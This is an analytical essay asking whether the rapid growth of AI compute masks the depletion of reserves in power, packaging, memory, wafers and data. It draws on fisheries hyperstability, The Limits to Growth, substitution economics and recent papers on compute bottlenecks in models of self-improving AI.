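# Does AI compute growth hide its bottlenecks? Substitution among power, chips, data and capital

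## How growth can hide a shrinking reserve

AI compute is the computing power that companies use to develop and run artificial intelligence systems. Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Analysts measure it in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100, a chip that Nvidia began selling in 2022. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year.

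Total compute kept rising through a run of shortages, any one of which might have been expected to hold it back. Between 2023 and 2026, people in the industry named several bottlenecks: the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory, the memory itself, electric power, and the silicon wafers on which factories print chips. Either the shortages were milder than they sounded or something else filled the gap. If something else did, it matters a good deal what it was and how much of it remains.

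### From money to a working model

The supply chain begins with capital expenditure, or capex, which here means spending on chips, data centres and power equipment. Epoch AI expects AI capex to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026. A chip designer such as Nvidia sends its designs to a manufacturer, usually the Taiwanese company TSMC, which prints the circuits on wafers and packages each processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from other suppliers. Assemblers then build the packaged chips into servers, which go into a data centre and need a great deal of electricity to run and cool. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts that to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or a little over one kilowatt for each.

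Even the last step, from sale to operation, takes long enough to noticeably reduce the number of chips in use. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if the delay is two quarters.

Developers use the working chips mainly for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, using a very large body of data, until the model performs well. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Training also needs data, so human-written text is an input along with power and chips.

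At any moment one of these inputs may be the binding constraint: the one whose shortage currently sets the pace, so that more of it would raise output at once. The idea is old. The systems modeller Donella Meadows, in *Thinking in Systems*, traces it to the chemist Justus von Liebig, who held that extra nitrogen does nothing for a field of grain that is short of phosphorus. (The rule is strict only where no input can stand in for another.)

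Meadows also describes a classic teaching model of a growing company. Its sales staff win more orders than the factory can fill, so the managers expand the factory. They hire quickly, and quality falls because the new workers lack training. Once training improves, orders rise again and overload the record-keeping system. The bottleneck moves three times because each part of the company grows later than the part before, even though the company never runs out of anything. A sequence of bottlenecks in AI is therefore weak evidence of trouble by itself.

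### Stocks that run down and flows that lag

Growth that depends on drawing down reserves would be a more serious problem. A reserve is a stock or spare capacity that users can draw on faster than it renews. Depletion is the shrinking of a reserve, whether or not total output is still growing.

Depletion means different things for different inputs. *Thinking in Systems* separates stock-limited resources, which are available all at once and run out sooner the faster people use them, from flow-limited ones, which can last indefinitely but only at a finite rate. Human-written text that no model has yet trained on is close to a pure stock, because people add little to it each year compared with what already exists. Developers can reuse a text after training, unlike oil after burning, but training leaves less text that is still new to the model.

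Wafers and gas turbines are flows, meaning that factories produce them at some monthly rate and this month's production does not reduce next month's. More factories would raise that rate after a lead time (the time from ordering new capacity to using it), so a turbine shortage is mostly a delay.

AI can grow at first by taking existing capacity from other users, but later its growth depends on how fast new capacity is built. Suppose AI chips use 10 percent of the wafers from a group of factories, phones and computers use the rest, and AI demand triples every year. Without any new factories, the AI share rises from 10 to 30 to 90 percent in two years, and the number of AI chips shows no sign of strain. In the third year, the same growth would need 270 percent of the factories' output. Whether growth then stops depends on whether anyone ordered new factories in the first year. Phone makers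 would have had plenty of warning, because they would have been bidding against AI companies for wafers all along.

Fast growth also makes a large reserve run out sooner than its size suggests. If use starts at u per year and grows at a continuous rate r, a stock S lasts for T = ln(1 + rS/u) / r years. When S is large, doubling it adds only about ln(2)/r years, which is the time it takes for use to double. In the oil-field model in *Thinking in Systems*, where the industry tries to grow by 5 percent a year, each doubling of the resource delays the peak of extraction by only about fourteen years. If use of an input tripled every year, the rate at which AI compute grew in 2025, doubling the reserve would add less than eight months. An input's use can grow more slowly than compute, and the gap between the two rates is one measure of how well developers are economising on that input.

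### Steady catches from a falling stock of fish

Fisheries have well-documented cases in which catches held up while the fish stock, the reserve behind them, collapsed. Biologists often lack a direct count of the fish, so they rely on the catch per unit of effort, such as the number of fish one angler catches on one trip. In *The illusion of plenty*, Erisman, Allen and colleagues (2011) tested that measure on two species of bass off southern California.

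Barred sand bass gather every summer to spawn at a handful of offshore sites, and charter boat crews knew where to find them. About 81 percent of the annual catch came from the three spawning months. Anglers' catch rates stayed roughly constant from 1963 to 2003. Three coastal power stations, which draw in fish with their cooling water, provided an independent measure. The 1,086 surveys of those fish between 1980 and 2008 indicated that the total mass of bass in the sea fell by 90 percent or more. The catch rate fell only near the end of that period, dropping 70 percent between 2000 and 2008, while the total catch fell 97 percent.

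Fisheries scientists call this hyperstability. The usual model is U = qN^b, where U is the catch rate, N the number of fish, and q a constant for how easy the fish are to catch. If b equals one, the catch rate falls in proportion to the number of fish. If b is below one, it falls more slowly while fish are plentiful and faster once they are rare. For kelp bass, the other species, Erisman and colleagues estimated b at 0.44 by comparing catch rates with the power-station surveys. At that value, a 90 percent loss of fish lowers the catch rate by only about 64 percent. For barred sand bass, they found no correlation between catch rates and the surveys.

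The kelp bass are a closer parallel to AI because they spawn at many reefs, and boats replaced each emptied site with another. The catch rate still fell steadily for decades, so moving between sites weakened the warning but did not remove it. Fishing was not the only cause of the losses, since the waters off California warmed from the late 1970s. This makes it harder to assign blame, but the catch rate failed as a gauge of the population either way.

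Some fisheries collapse suddenly after a long period of steady catches, but these hidden collapses are a minority even among fisheries that collapse. *Sustainable fishing harvest rates for fluctuating fish and invertebrate stocks* cites an analysis of 1,519 series of landings that contained 366 collapses, some of them after years of apparent stability. *Caribbean red snapper fishing performance indicators in Brazilian amazon shelf* reports that 33 percent of collapsed fisheries declined smoothly, 45 percent declined erratically, and 21 percent fell abruptly from a plateau of high catches.

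Total AI compute is like a fishery's catch. It is a poor measure of reserves, which must be counted separately. The comparison fails in one important respect, because unlike a spawning ground, chip manufacturing capacity can be added. TSMC can build another factory and has a commercial reason to do so when wafers are scarce.

### *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) makes the best-known argument that growth moves from one limit to the next. In this study for the Club of Rome, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built World3, a computer model of the world's population, industry, food, resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. In the standard run, industry uses up the resources that are easy to extract, has to put more and more capital into extracting the rest, and finally cannot replace its own worn-out equipment.

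The team then lifted the limits, beginning with resources.

| Assumption in the run | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| No major change in past behaviour | Depletion of resources |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that lowers the need for new material to a quarter | Pollution |
| As above, with pollution per unit of output also down to a quarter | Food shortage |
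| As above, with double the yield from farmland | Pollution, because industry has grown fourfold |
| Resource and pollution measures, with perfect birth control in place of higher yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
| All of these measures together | Eroded land, scarce resources and pollution at once |

The last run ends in what the book calls "three simultaneous crises". Each remedy raises a limit once, by a fixed factor, while growth continues to press on all the limits. Raising the nearest limit gives the economy time to grow toward the others.

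Fast growth can also bring shortages close together even when it hides none of them. If one limit is ten times as large as another, an economy growing at 5 percent a year reaches them about 47 years apart, while one that triples every year reaches them about two years apart. Several AI inputs could therefore run short within a short period simply because the industry is growing so fast.

Meadows and colleagues insisted that none of the runs was a prediction, but elsewhere in the book they wrote less cautiously that without major change growth "will certainly stop within the next century". Over the following decades, they most consistently defended the mechanism. Donella Meadows (1988) wrote that a society may overcome one limit by substitution only to meet another, and that problems it pushes elsewhere return later, "often all at once". In *Thinking in Systems* she wrote more generally that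 "layers of limits" surround anything that grows, and that growth itself changes which limit is tightest.

Meadows, Meadows and Randers conceded in their 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, that if only a few stocks were falling while others held steady or rose, one could argue that substitution would let growth continue. Their case rested on many stocks falling together, which one can check.

Later work by Meadows, Randers and Meadows also suggests how separate shortages might become a shared shortage of capital. In one scenario in *A Synopsis* of their thirty-year update, better technology holds off pollution, hunger and resource scarcity, but its cost eventually takes the capital that growth needs. This can happen without any single physical input running out, because the substitutes all draw on the same budget.

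### The economists' reply

Critics attacked the book from the start. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* describes a rebuttal from the University of Sussex that was longer than the original, and a complaint that nobody needs such an elaborate model to show that exponential growth must end some day. The more damaging objection concerns substitution. Lofdahl's *On the Confounding of Overshoot and Collapse Predictions by Economic Dynamics* cites a 1997 critique in *The Economist* that reviewed predicted shortages of oil, gas, tin, copper and other materials and found that none had occurred. As scarcity raised prices, firms explored for new deposits, improved their methods or switched materials.

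The record of reserves supports the critics more than it supports World3. *A Synopsis*, written by the modellers themselves, reports that known reserves of oil and gas rose relative to annual production between 1970 and 2000. It also predicted that oil production would peak "probably within the next decade", but the world was producing more oil in the early 2020s than when they wrote it.

The most famous test was a bet between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected growing scarcity. In 1980 Simon let Ehrlich choose five metals and a period of at least a year. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten in total, and a period of ten years. By 1990 all five metals had become cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576. Simon won partly because of the starting date, since metals were expensive in 1980 and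 a recession soon followed. Ehrlich would have won the same bet over the 2000s, when Chinese industry was buying metal on an enormous scale. Prices over a decade reflect how well supply kept up with demand during that time, and are a weak guide to how much metal is left in the ground.

High prices do not always help, either. *Thinking in Systems* models a nonrenewable resource whose rising price brings the industry more profit, so the industry builds more equipment and the resource runs down faster at the end. For a flow such as turbines or wafers, the same extra investment relieves the shortage if it comes early enough. The economists' argument is therefore much stronger for the parts of the AI supply chain that people can build than for a fixed stock with no good substitute.

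Lofdahl, himself a modeller, replies to critics that unsustainable growth can continue for a long time without any shortage, so a failed forecast may be wrong only about the timing. He is right about the dynamics, but if a shortage confirms the theory and the absence of one only means that it will come later, no observation of output could count against the theory.

### Two explanations for the growth of AI compute

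One explanation for the smooth growth of AI compute is hidden depletion. In this account, developers keep replacing whatever input is scarce, so total compute keeps growing while the reserves behind it shrink, until several inputs limit growth at about the same time. If this is right, several reserves should be shrinking at once, each new substitute should cost more than the last or depend on inputs that are also getting scarce, and independent estimates of when the reserves will run out should give similar dates.

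The rival explanation is ordinary substitution, in which a shortage raises prices, firms respond by ordering new capacity, and that capacity arrives after its lead time. Prices should then fall, or at least be lower than they would otherwise have been, and spare capacity should recover in one part of the supply chain while it shrinks in another. Growth may slow temporarily, or permanently if money runs short, but there is no reason to expect the physical limits to be reached at the same time.

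Rising compute, moving bottlenecks and high prices during a shortage are consistent with both accounts. Choosing between them requires knowing how large each reserve is, how much each replacement costs, and whether new supply will arrive before the spare capacity runs out. The answer may differ between inputs. For example, the supply of text not yet used for training could run out permanently, while turbines could just be delayed.

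## When one input can replace another

Whether a shortage of power or memory stops AI compute from growing, or only makes growth more expensive, depends on how easily something else can do the same job. Economists study this with a production function, a formula for the output that a given set of inputs can yield. A common form, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, combines two inputs X and Z as follows:

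Y = (aX^ρ + (1 − a)Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, and a is a weight between zero and one that sets the importance of X. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If the price of Z rises by 1 percent relative to the price of X, a cost-minimising firm will use about σ percent more X for each unit of Z. Economists call two inputs complements when σ is below one and substitutes when it is above one.

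When the elasticity is zero, the firm needs its inputs in fixed proportions, and output equals the smaller of X and Z. This is the strict form of Liebig's rule about nitrogen and phosphorus. A packaged AI chip comes close to this case, because its design fixes the number of memory stacks beside each processor, and a spare processor cannot replace a missing stack.

At an elasticity of one, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, *Y* = *X*^*a* *Z*^(1 − *a*), in which a 1 percent increase in *X* always raises output by about *a* percent. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, applied this function to AI research, with computing hardware and researchers as the two inputs. They set the exponent on hardware at 0.20 because US research and development organisations spend about 80 percent of their value added on pay. At that value, doubling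 the hardware raises output by only 15 percent, and hardware that doubles every two years would by itself double output every ten. Papers and patents did double about every ten years, although scores on machine-learning benchmarks rose faster. This match is weak evidence about substitution, because the Cobb-Douglas function assumes an elasticity of one.

### One input quadruples and the other stands still

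Suppose X and Z have equal weights, and one unit of each yields one unit of output. A developer then quadruples X and leaves Z unchanged.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output (1 before) | Shadow price of Z afterwards | Z's share of the value of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.28 | 80% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 100% |

The shadow price is the output that one more unit of Z would add. It starts at 0.5 in the first three rows. In the last row it starts at zero, because the two inputs match exactly and extra Z alone would add nothing. It then jumps to one, because each further unit of Z can be used with idle X.

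At an elasticity of 0.5, output can at most double, however much X the developer buys. The first quadrupling of X adds 60 percent to output, the second adds 18 percent and the third less than 5 percent. During the first quadrupling, Z's shadow price, the value of one more unit of Z, rises to 2.56 times its initial level. Z is therefore already seriously short while output growth still looks healthy. With fixed proportions there is less warning, because Z's shadow price stays at zero until the spare Z runs out.

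The right elasticity of substitution depends on how one groups the inputs. A chip runs equally well on electricity from the grid or from a gas turbine next door, so those two sources are close substitutes even if one costs much more. Electricity and chips are poor substitutes for each other. A data centre therefore needs power, processors and memory in roughly fixed proportions, but it can get some of them from more than one source. Most of the substitution that could hide a shortage is between sources of the same input, and it can continue only while at least one source can still expand.

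Elasticities also tend to rise with time, so an input that is nearly irreplaceable during a shortage can be fairly easy to economise on over a decade. An operator with too little power this month can do little except leave some chips off, but over several years chip designers can get more computation from each watt.

### When a finite resource is essential

In 1974, two years after *The Limits to Growth*, economists used the same production functions to ask whether an economy could last forever on a nonrenewable resource. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal studied the question in *The Optimal Depletion of Exhaustible Resources*, and Robert Solow in *Intergenerational Equity and Exhaustible Resources*. Their answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between the resource and capital, meaning machines and other equipment that people can build.

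If the elasticity is above one, the resource is inessential, because capital alone can produce something. If it is below one, each unit of the resource supports only a limited amount of output, however much capital is used with it. In the example above, with an elasticity of 0.5, the limit is two units of output per unit of Z. A stock of 100 units could support at most 200 units of output in total, so production must eventually dwindle to nothing.

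Cobb-Douglas is the borderline case. Output is zero without any of the resource, but a growing stock of capital can make up for using less and less of it. Assuming a constant population and equipment that does not wear out, Solow showed that consumption can stay constant forever if capital's exponent is larger than the resource's, even without technical progress.

The result could apply to human-written text that no model has yet trained on. For flows such as electricity and wafers, a low elasticity of substitution limits only how fast companies can add compute, and new capacity raises that limit.

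Even text fits the theorem imperfectly, because developers can reuse it. If they also learn to get more from each page every year, the ceiling on output per page keeps rising, and total output may have no limit even at a low elasticity. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite opposing views on whether this is happening in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. One group of researchers argues that most progress in algorithms lets developers get more from the same data. Beren Millidge argues that most apparent progress in algorithms is progress in the data, through better filtering and costly new material. If Millidge is right, the supply of good data matters much more than the record of algorithmic progress suggests.

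### How long a reserve lasts

The CES function leaves out time. A developer can put off a shortage by taking an input away from other users, and three numbers determine how long that works. Let AI use a share s of today's supply. Let the whole supply grow by a factor h each year and AI's use by a factor g. After T years, measured in units of today's supply, AI uses s·g^T out of a total of h^T. The reserve is gone when the two are equal, which happens when (g/h)^T = 1/s. Taking logarithms gives

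T = ln(1/s) / ln(g/h)

In the earlier wafer example, a tenth of output is in use, use triples every year and no new factories are built, so the formula gives 2.1 years. If the factories had raised their output by half each year, g/h would have been 2 and the reserve would have lasted 3.3 years.

| Growth of AI's use relative to supply (g/h) | Supply half used today | Supply one-tenth used today | Gap |
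|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.8 years | 12.6 years | 8.8 years |
| 2 | 1.0 year | 3.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 3 | 0.6 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |

Fast growth again makes inputs with unequal limits run out at nearly the same time. With g/h at 2, an input that looks almost untouched runs out little more than two years after one that is already half used. Similar exhaustion dates are therefore weak evidence of hidden depletion. A rise in h for the inputs in short supply is more informative, because the reserve never runs out if h catches up with g.

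The formula is optimistic in one respect, because AI companies will not take all of any supply. Some other users would pay almost anything for the last part of it. If AI companies could take at most half, a supply that is one-tenth used today would last 2.3 years at g/h = 2 instead of 3.3. The formula is also pessimistic in holding g constant, since a shortage raises the price and companies then look for ways to use less.

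Exhausting such a reserve is also much less severe than the collapse of a fish stock, because AI companies that had outbid other buyers for all the spare wafers would keep getting those wafers every month. Their use would then grow only as fast as total supply. In the example with expanding factories, it would go from tripling each year to growing 50 percent a year. The same formula applies to a developer that enlarges its share of the world's existing compute.

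### Several shortages at once can be good planning

A firm that invests well aims to reach the limits of its power, chips and memory at about the same time, so shortages of all three in one year would not necessarily mean that the industry had used up its reserves. Each H100-equivalent needs a little over one kilowatt, so a 100-megawatt site can run about 90,000. An owner who installs 60,000 pays for unused power, while one who buys 120,000 has 30,000 sitting idle as newer chips make them obsolete. The cheapest plan leaves no spare power or chips. Adding only one of the two would then not raise output, but losing either would reduce it.

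The same logic holds when inputs can partly replace each other. A firm that minimises its costs buys each input until the last dollar spent on it adds as much output as the last dollar spent on any other. Cunningham and colleagues write this condition as p = μ·∂R/∂X, where p is an input's price, ∂R/∂X is the output that one more unit of it adds, and μ is the same for every input. They use the condition to infer from spending how much each input contributes to research. It also implies that a well-run firm does not pay for spare capacity behind another bottleneck, because that capacity would have a shadow price of zero.

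Lead times do not change the argument much if firms can anticipate them. A company that expects to wait three years for power and one year for chips orders the power first and the chips two years later, so both arrive together. A long period with every part of the chain at full capacity could therefore mean that orders were well matched.

Prices can help distinguish good planning from joint depletion. In a well-planned supply chain, the price of each input stays near the cost of adding more of it. With joint depletion, prices rise well above that cost and stay there.

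The planning argument is weaker for a whole industry than for one firm. Chip designers, memory makers and electric utilities each make their own forecasts, and a supplier that doubts the boom will last may build less than its customers want. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when firms do not fully minimise their costs, we can infer from their spending only what they believe each input is worth. Some spare capacity is also sensible when demand is uncertain. Chips left idle for lack of power would point to a mistaken forecast, and one such mistake can delay a great deal of compute even if no reserve has run out.

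### Researchers in place of compute

If chips become scarce, a developer might get more out of each one by doing more research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace compute. They wanted to know whether automated researchers could keep improving AI software without more compute. If research labour and compute are complements, even a vast number of these researchers would soon lack the compute to test their ideas.

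Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method rests on the CES function. A firm that minimises its costs chooses its compute K and staff H so that

ln(K/H) = constant + σ·ln(w/r)

where w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. When labour becomes more expensive relative to compute, the firm uses more compute per employee, and the strength of that response is the elasticity. They estimated it at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

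In a second version, they counted the experiments a company could run at close to full scale instead of units of compute, because useful experiments may have to grow with the largest models. This version adds the company's training compute to the regression. The estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity cannot be negative in this theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, a value that would mean the inputs are used in fixed proportions.

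The two versions measure the same spending in different units. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages and took a growing share of the companies' spending, which indicates that compute substitutes for labor. But the largest training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so a full-scale experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. If the unit is the experiment, the share rose along with the price, which indicates that compute and labor are complements.

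The data are not good enough to show which unit is right. The staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business database, and do not separate researchers from other employees. Some wages come from company accounts, and the rest from job advertisements and salary websites. The weakest figure is research compute. A press report said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which helps explain why that regression fits almost perfectly. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed over time.

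An Epoch AI estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, suggests that the ratio is at least uncertain. It puts experiments at about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs at 10 percent. The definitions may differ, and an error in the ratio would not matter if the ratio stayed constant, because it would change only the constant in the equation. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio stayed constant.

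The finding of easy substitution is also less stable than it looks from the headline number. The first estimate drops to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) with observations from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices, which would make the inputs complements rather than substitutes. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but the difference is large for their own question. In their model, an elasticity below one rules out explosive growth from software alone unless new ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible.

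Both later joined Cunningham and colleagues in calling the findings inconclusive. The 2026 paper proposes an experiment in which an AI company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Neither estimate applies to chips and power. Even if researchers can easily replace research compute, hiring more of them will not let a data centre run on half its electricity this year. An elasticity near zero between researchers and research compute also doesn't make it harder to replace a grid connection with a gas turbine. The estimates are relevant to physical shortages only because they bear on whether better software could make up for slower growth in compute. If the first estimate is close to the truth, developers could respond to a chip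 shortage by doing more research. If the second is, the shortage would also slow the research that might let them manage with fewer chips.

### Bottlenecks in models of self-improving AI

Several theoretical papers from 2026 deal with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing part of the research that produces their successors. Much of this work is about whether software advances alone could cause an "intelligence explosion", a drastic acceleration of AI progress with a roughly fixed stock of compute. That would be the most extreme substitution, because research effort would replace additional chips, power and memory together.

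In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence "mixed" on whether limited compute would prevent such an explosion. They take Whitfill and Wu's results to mean that an explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they consider it unclear whether experiments must grow that fast. Researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments and might learn to do it better, or turn to methods that need less compute. But Chan and colleagues also note that past software progress came while compute was growing fast. Some advances, including the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only at large scale. The historical record may therefore overstate what researchers could achieve if the supply of chips stopped growing.

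*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) assumes that research consists of many complementary tasks, with an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.61 (range 0 to 0.83). AI can do a share α of the tasks, and L human researchers do the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output cannot exceed L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)). At σ = 0.61, halving the share of tasks that only humans can do raises this ceiling almost sixfold, because the same people concentrate on fewer tasks. Explosive growth is therefore possible even with an elasticity below one, provided that AI keeps taking over tasks quickly enough and becomes cheaper to run. Explosive growth occurred in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, but he declines to treat this figure as a probability.

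Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, using a model that covers research across the economy. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

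In both papers, the way around a bottleneck is to shrink the part of the work that resists replacement. Data centres have no close equivalent. AI may eventually take over nearly every research task, but a chip will still need electricity. Tadepalli also holds the physical stock of compute fixed and leaves out possible shortages of compute for training and experiments, so his 49 percent can't be used to estimate how much a chip shortage would matter.

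Cunningham and colleagues include more of the possible bottlenecks: human labour, data, and compute for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers. In one of their examples, training requires two processes, and the compute each one uses adds to the total. If the processes have efficiencies A₁ and A₂, overall efficiency A follows 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, a CES function with an elasticity of 0.5. If the two are equally efficient at first and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress is fast until the process that hasn't improved accounts for most of the compute.

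Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close AI is to an acceleration that could continue without more compute or staff. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score on many tests, and calculate that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using AI after a rise of about 16 points, which works out at 9 percent per point, compounded, and they think the engineers probably overestimated. The inputs are rough, and the gain per point appears to be rising. On these numbers, though, AI progress in 2026 still depended on growth in compute and staff, and shortages of physical inputs could still slow it.

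Time can also be a bottleneck. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that recent models often treat compute as roughly constant, assuming it would grow much more slowly than software improves. He shows that capability can grow towards infinity within a finite time only if the duration of each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. Any step with a minimum length, such as a training run, would rule that out. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises another common assumption, that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Some work has to happen in sequence, and extra researchers cannot shorten it.

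Physical shortages have a smaller role in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026). In its basic model, self-improvement amplifies itself when each gain in research ability produces enough further research to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next advance. More compute speeds up progress without changing whether that condition holds, and a lack of infrastructure can limit how much AI a company deploys while the research loop keeps amplifying. Burtsev makes an exception for a laboratory that produces ideas faster than it can test them. Less of each gain then reaches the next system, and a shortage of compute for experiments would weaken the loop itself.

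## Chips: packaging, memory, wafers and lithography tools

TSMC prints logic dies, which do an AI chip's arithmetic, dozens at a time on 30-centimetre wafers. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks layers of memory circuits so that data can move in and out faster. TSMC then joins logic and memory on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, a process it calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the two, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

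A chip's design fixes the proportions of logic, memory and packaging, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the arithmetic. To finish N chips, a designer needs W logic wafers:

W = N / (d · y · p)

Here d is the number of chips one wafer could supply dies for, y is the share of dies that work, and p is the share of packages that survive assembly. The memory and packaging needed also equal N/p times the amount for one chip, because the die and memory in a failed package are lost. Raising p from 90 to 95 percent would therefore give almost 6 percent more chips from the same wafers, memory and packaging. But there is little left to gain, because Epoch AI already puts p at 95 to 99 percent for the older version of CoWoS and only somewhat lower for the version in Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

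Designers can change the proportions of memory and logic in each new chip. So far they have added memory, going from 80 gigabytes in Nvidia's H100 to 141 in the H200 and 288 in the B300. They did so while memory was becoming scarcer, which suggests that logic is a poor substitute for it.

### From packaging to memory

Epoch AI estimated what share of the world's supply of each component went to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four leading US designers of AI chips.

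| Quarter | Share of CoWoS packaging | Share of HBM, by value |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 (Q4) | 98% | 64% |
| Early 2025 (Q1) | 99% | 85% |
| Mid-2025 (Q3) | 86% | 92% |
| Late 2025 (Q4) | 84% | 97% |

Packaging was the first bottleneck. The four designers already took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025, so they could gain little by outbidding other customers, and TSMC had to build more capacity. It went from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. The designers' share then settled at roughly 80 to 85 percent.

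By then memory was short, and here the designers did have a reserve to draw on. Chinese companies had been large buyers of HBM. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China in December 2024 alone, just before US export controls closed that market. The four US designers increased their spending on HBM from $12.1 billion in 2024 to $31.5 billion in 2025. If they had kept their 2024 share of a market that grew to $35 billion, they would have bought only about $23.5 billion. Roughly $11 billion of the increase therefore came from a larger market and $8 billion from other buyers' share, which they can take only once. (These are dollar values, so part of the market's growth reflects newer and more expensive memory.)

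The quarterly figures are uncertain because TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity and the HBM estimates rely heavily on one research firm's market shares. Epoch AI also assigned most of Nvidia's unfinished chips and stockpiled memory at the turn of the year to the last quarter of 2025, so the 97 percent figure may be somewhat high. The annual change, from about 66 percent of HBM in 2024 to about 90 percent in 2025, is more reliable.

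Epoch AI estimated in its announcement that the same four companies used only about 11 percent of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, though the methodology gives about 7 percent for 2024 and 10 percent for 2025. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment used most of the rest. The factories were busy, but AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, which made these wafers by far the largest reserve in the chip supply chain.

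### Wafers that used to go to phones

AI companies began to use up that reserve in 2026, when all the main AI chips moved to N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre family of processes. Nvidia's Rubin chips, Google's recent TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all need it. Apple and other makers of phone and computer chips were already using it.

The most detailed figures come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its forecasts and does not publish the models behind them. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) puts AI's share of TSMC's N3 output at just under 60 percent in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Epoch AI estimated N3 production from TSMC's published revenue, and its wafer counts for 2025 were 4 to 13 percent above those of SemiAnalysis. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well for 2025, but this does not test the forecast for 2027.

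The rise from about 10 percent to 60 percent is also less abrupt than it seems, because the two figures cover different chips and wafers. Epoch AI measured the four designers' AI processors as a share of all 3- to 5-nanometre wafers, and most AI chips in 2025 used the older 5-nanometre family. SemiAnalysis counts only N3 wafers and includes the host processors and networking chips in AI servers.

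Raising AI's share of N3 output from 60 to 86 percent would give it 43 percent more wafers even if TSMC added no capacity. Taking every remaining wafer after that would add only 16 percent. If the forecast is right, AI will have few N3 wafers left to take from other customers by the end of 2027, and its use of N3 will then grow about as fast as TSMC adds capacity. Some phone makers are moving to the newer 2-nanometre process (N2) anyway, so AI companies are not pushing all of them out, though Chiam and colleagues think the N3 shortage is speeding up the move.

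SemiAnalysis expected phone chips to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. Moving 5 percent of them to AI would allow about 100,000 more Rubin processors, and moving 25 percent would allow about 700,000. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimates that one gigawatt of Rubin capacity takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, so a quarter of the phone wafers would supply about 2 gigawatts. Patel expects the United States to add roughly 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. Even this severe cut to phone production would therefore add only about a tenth to that, and the 5 percent cut would add about 2 percent.

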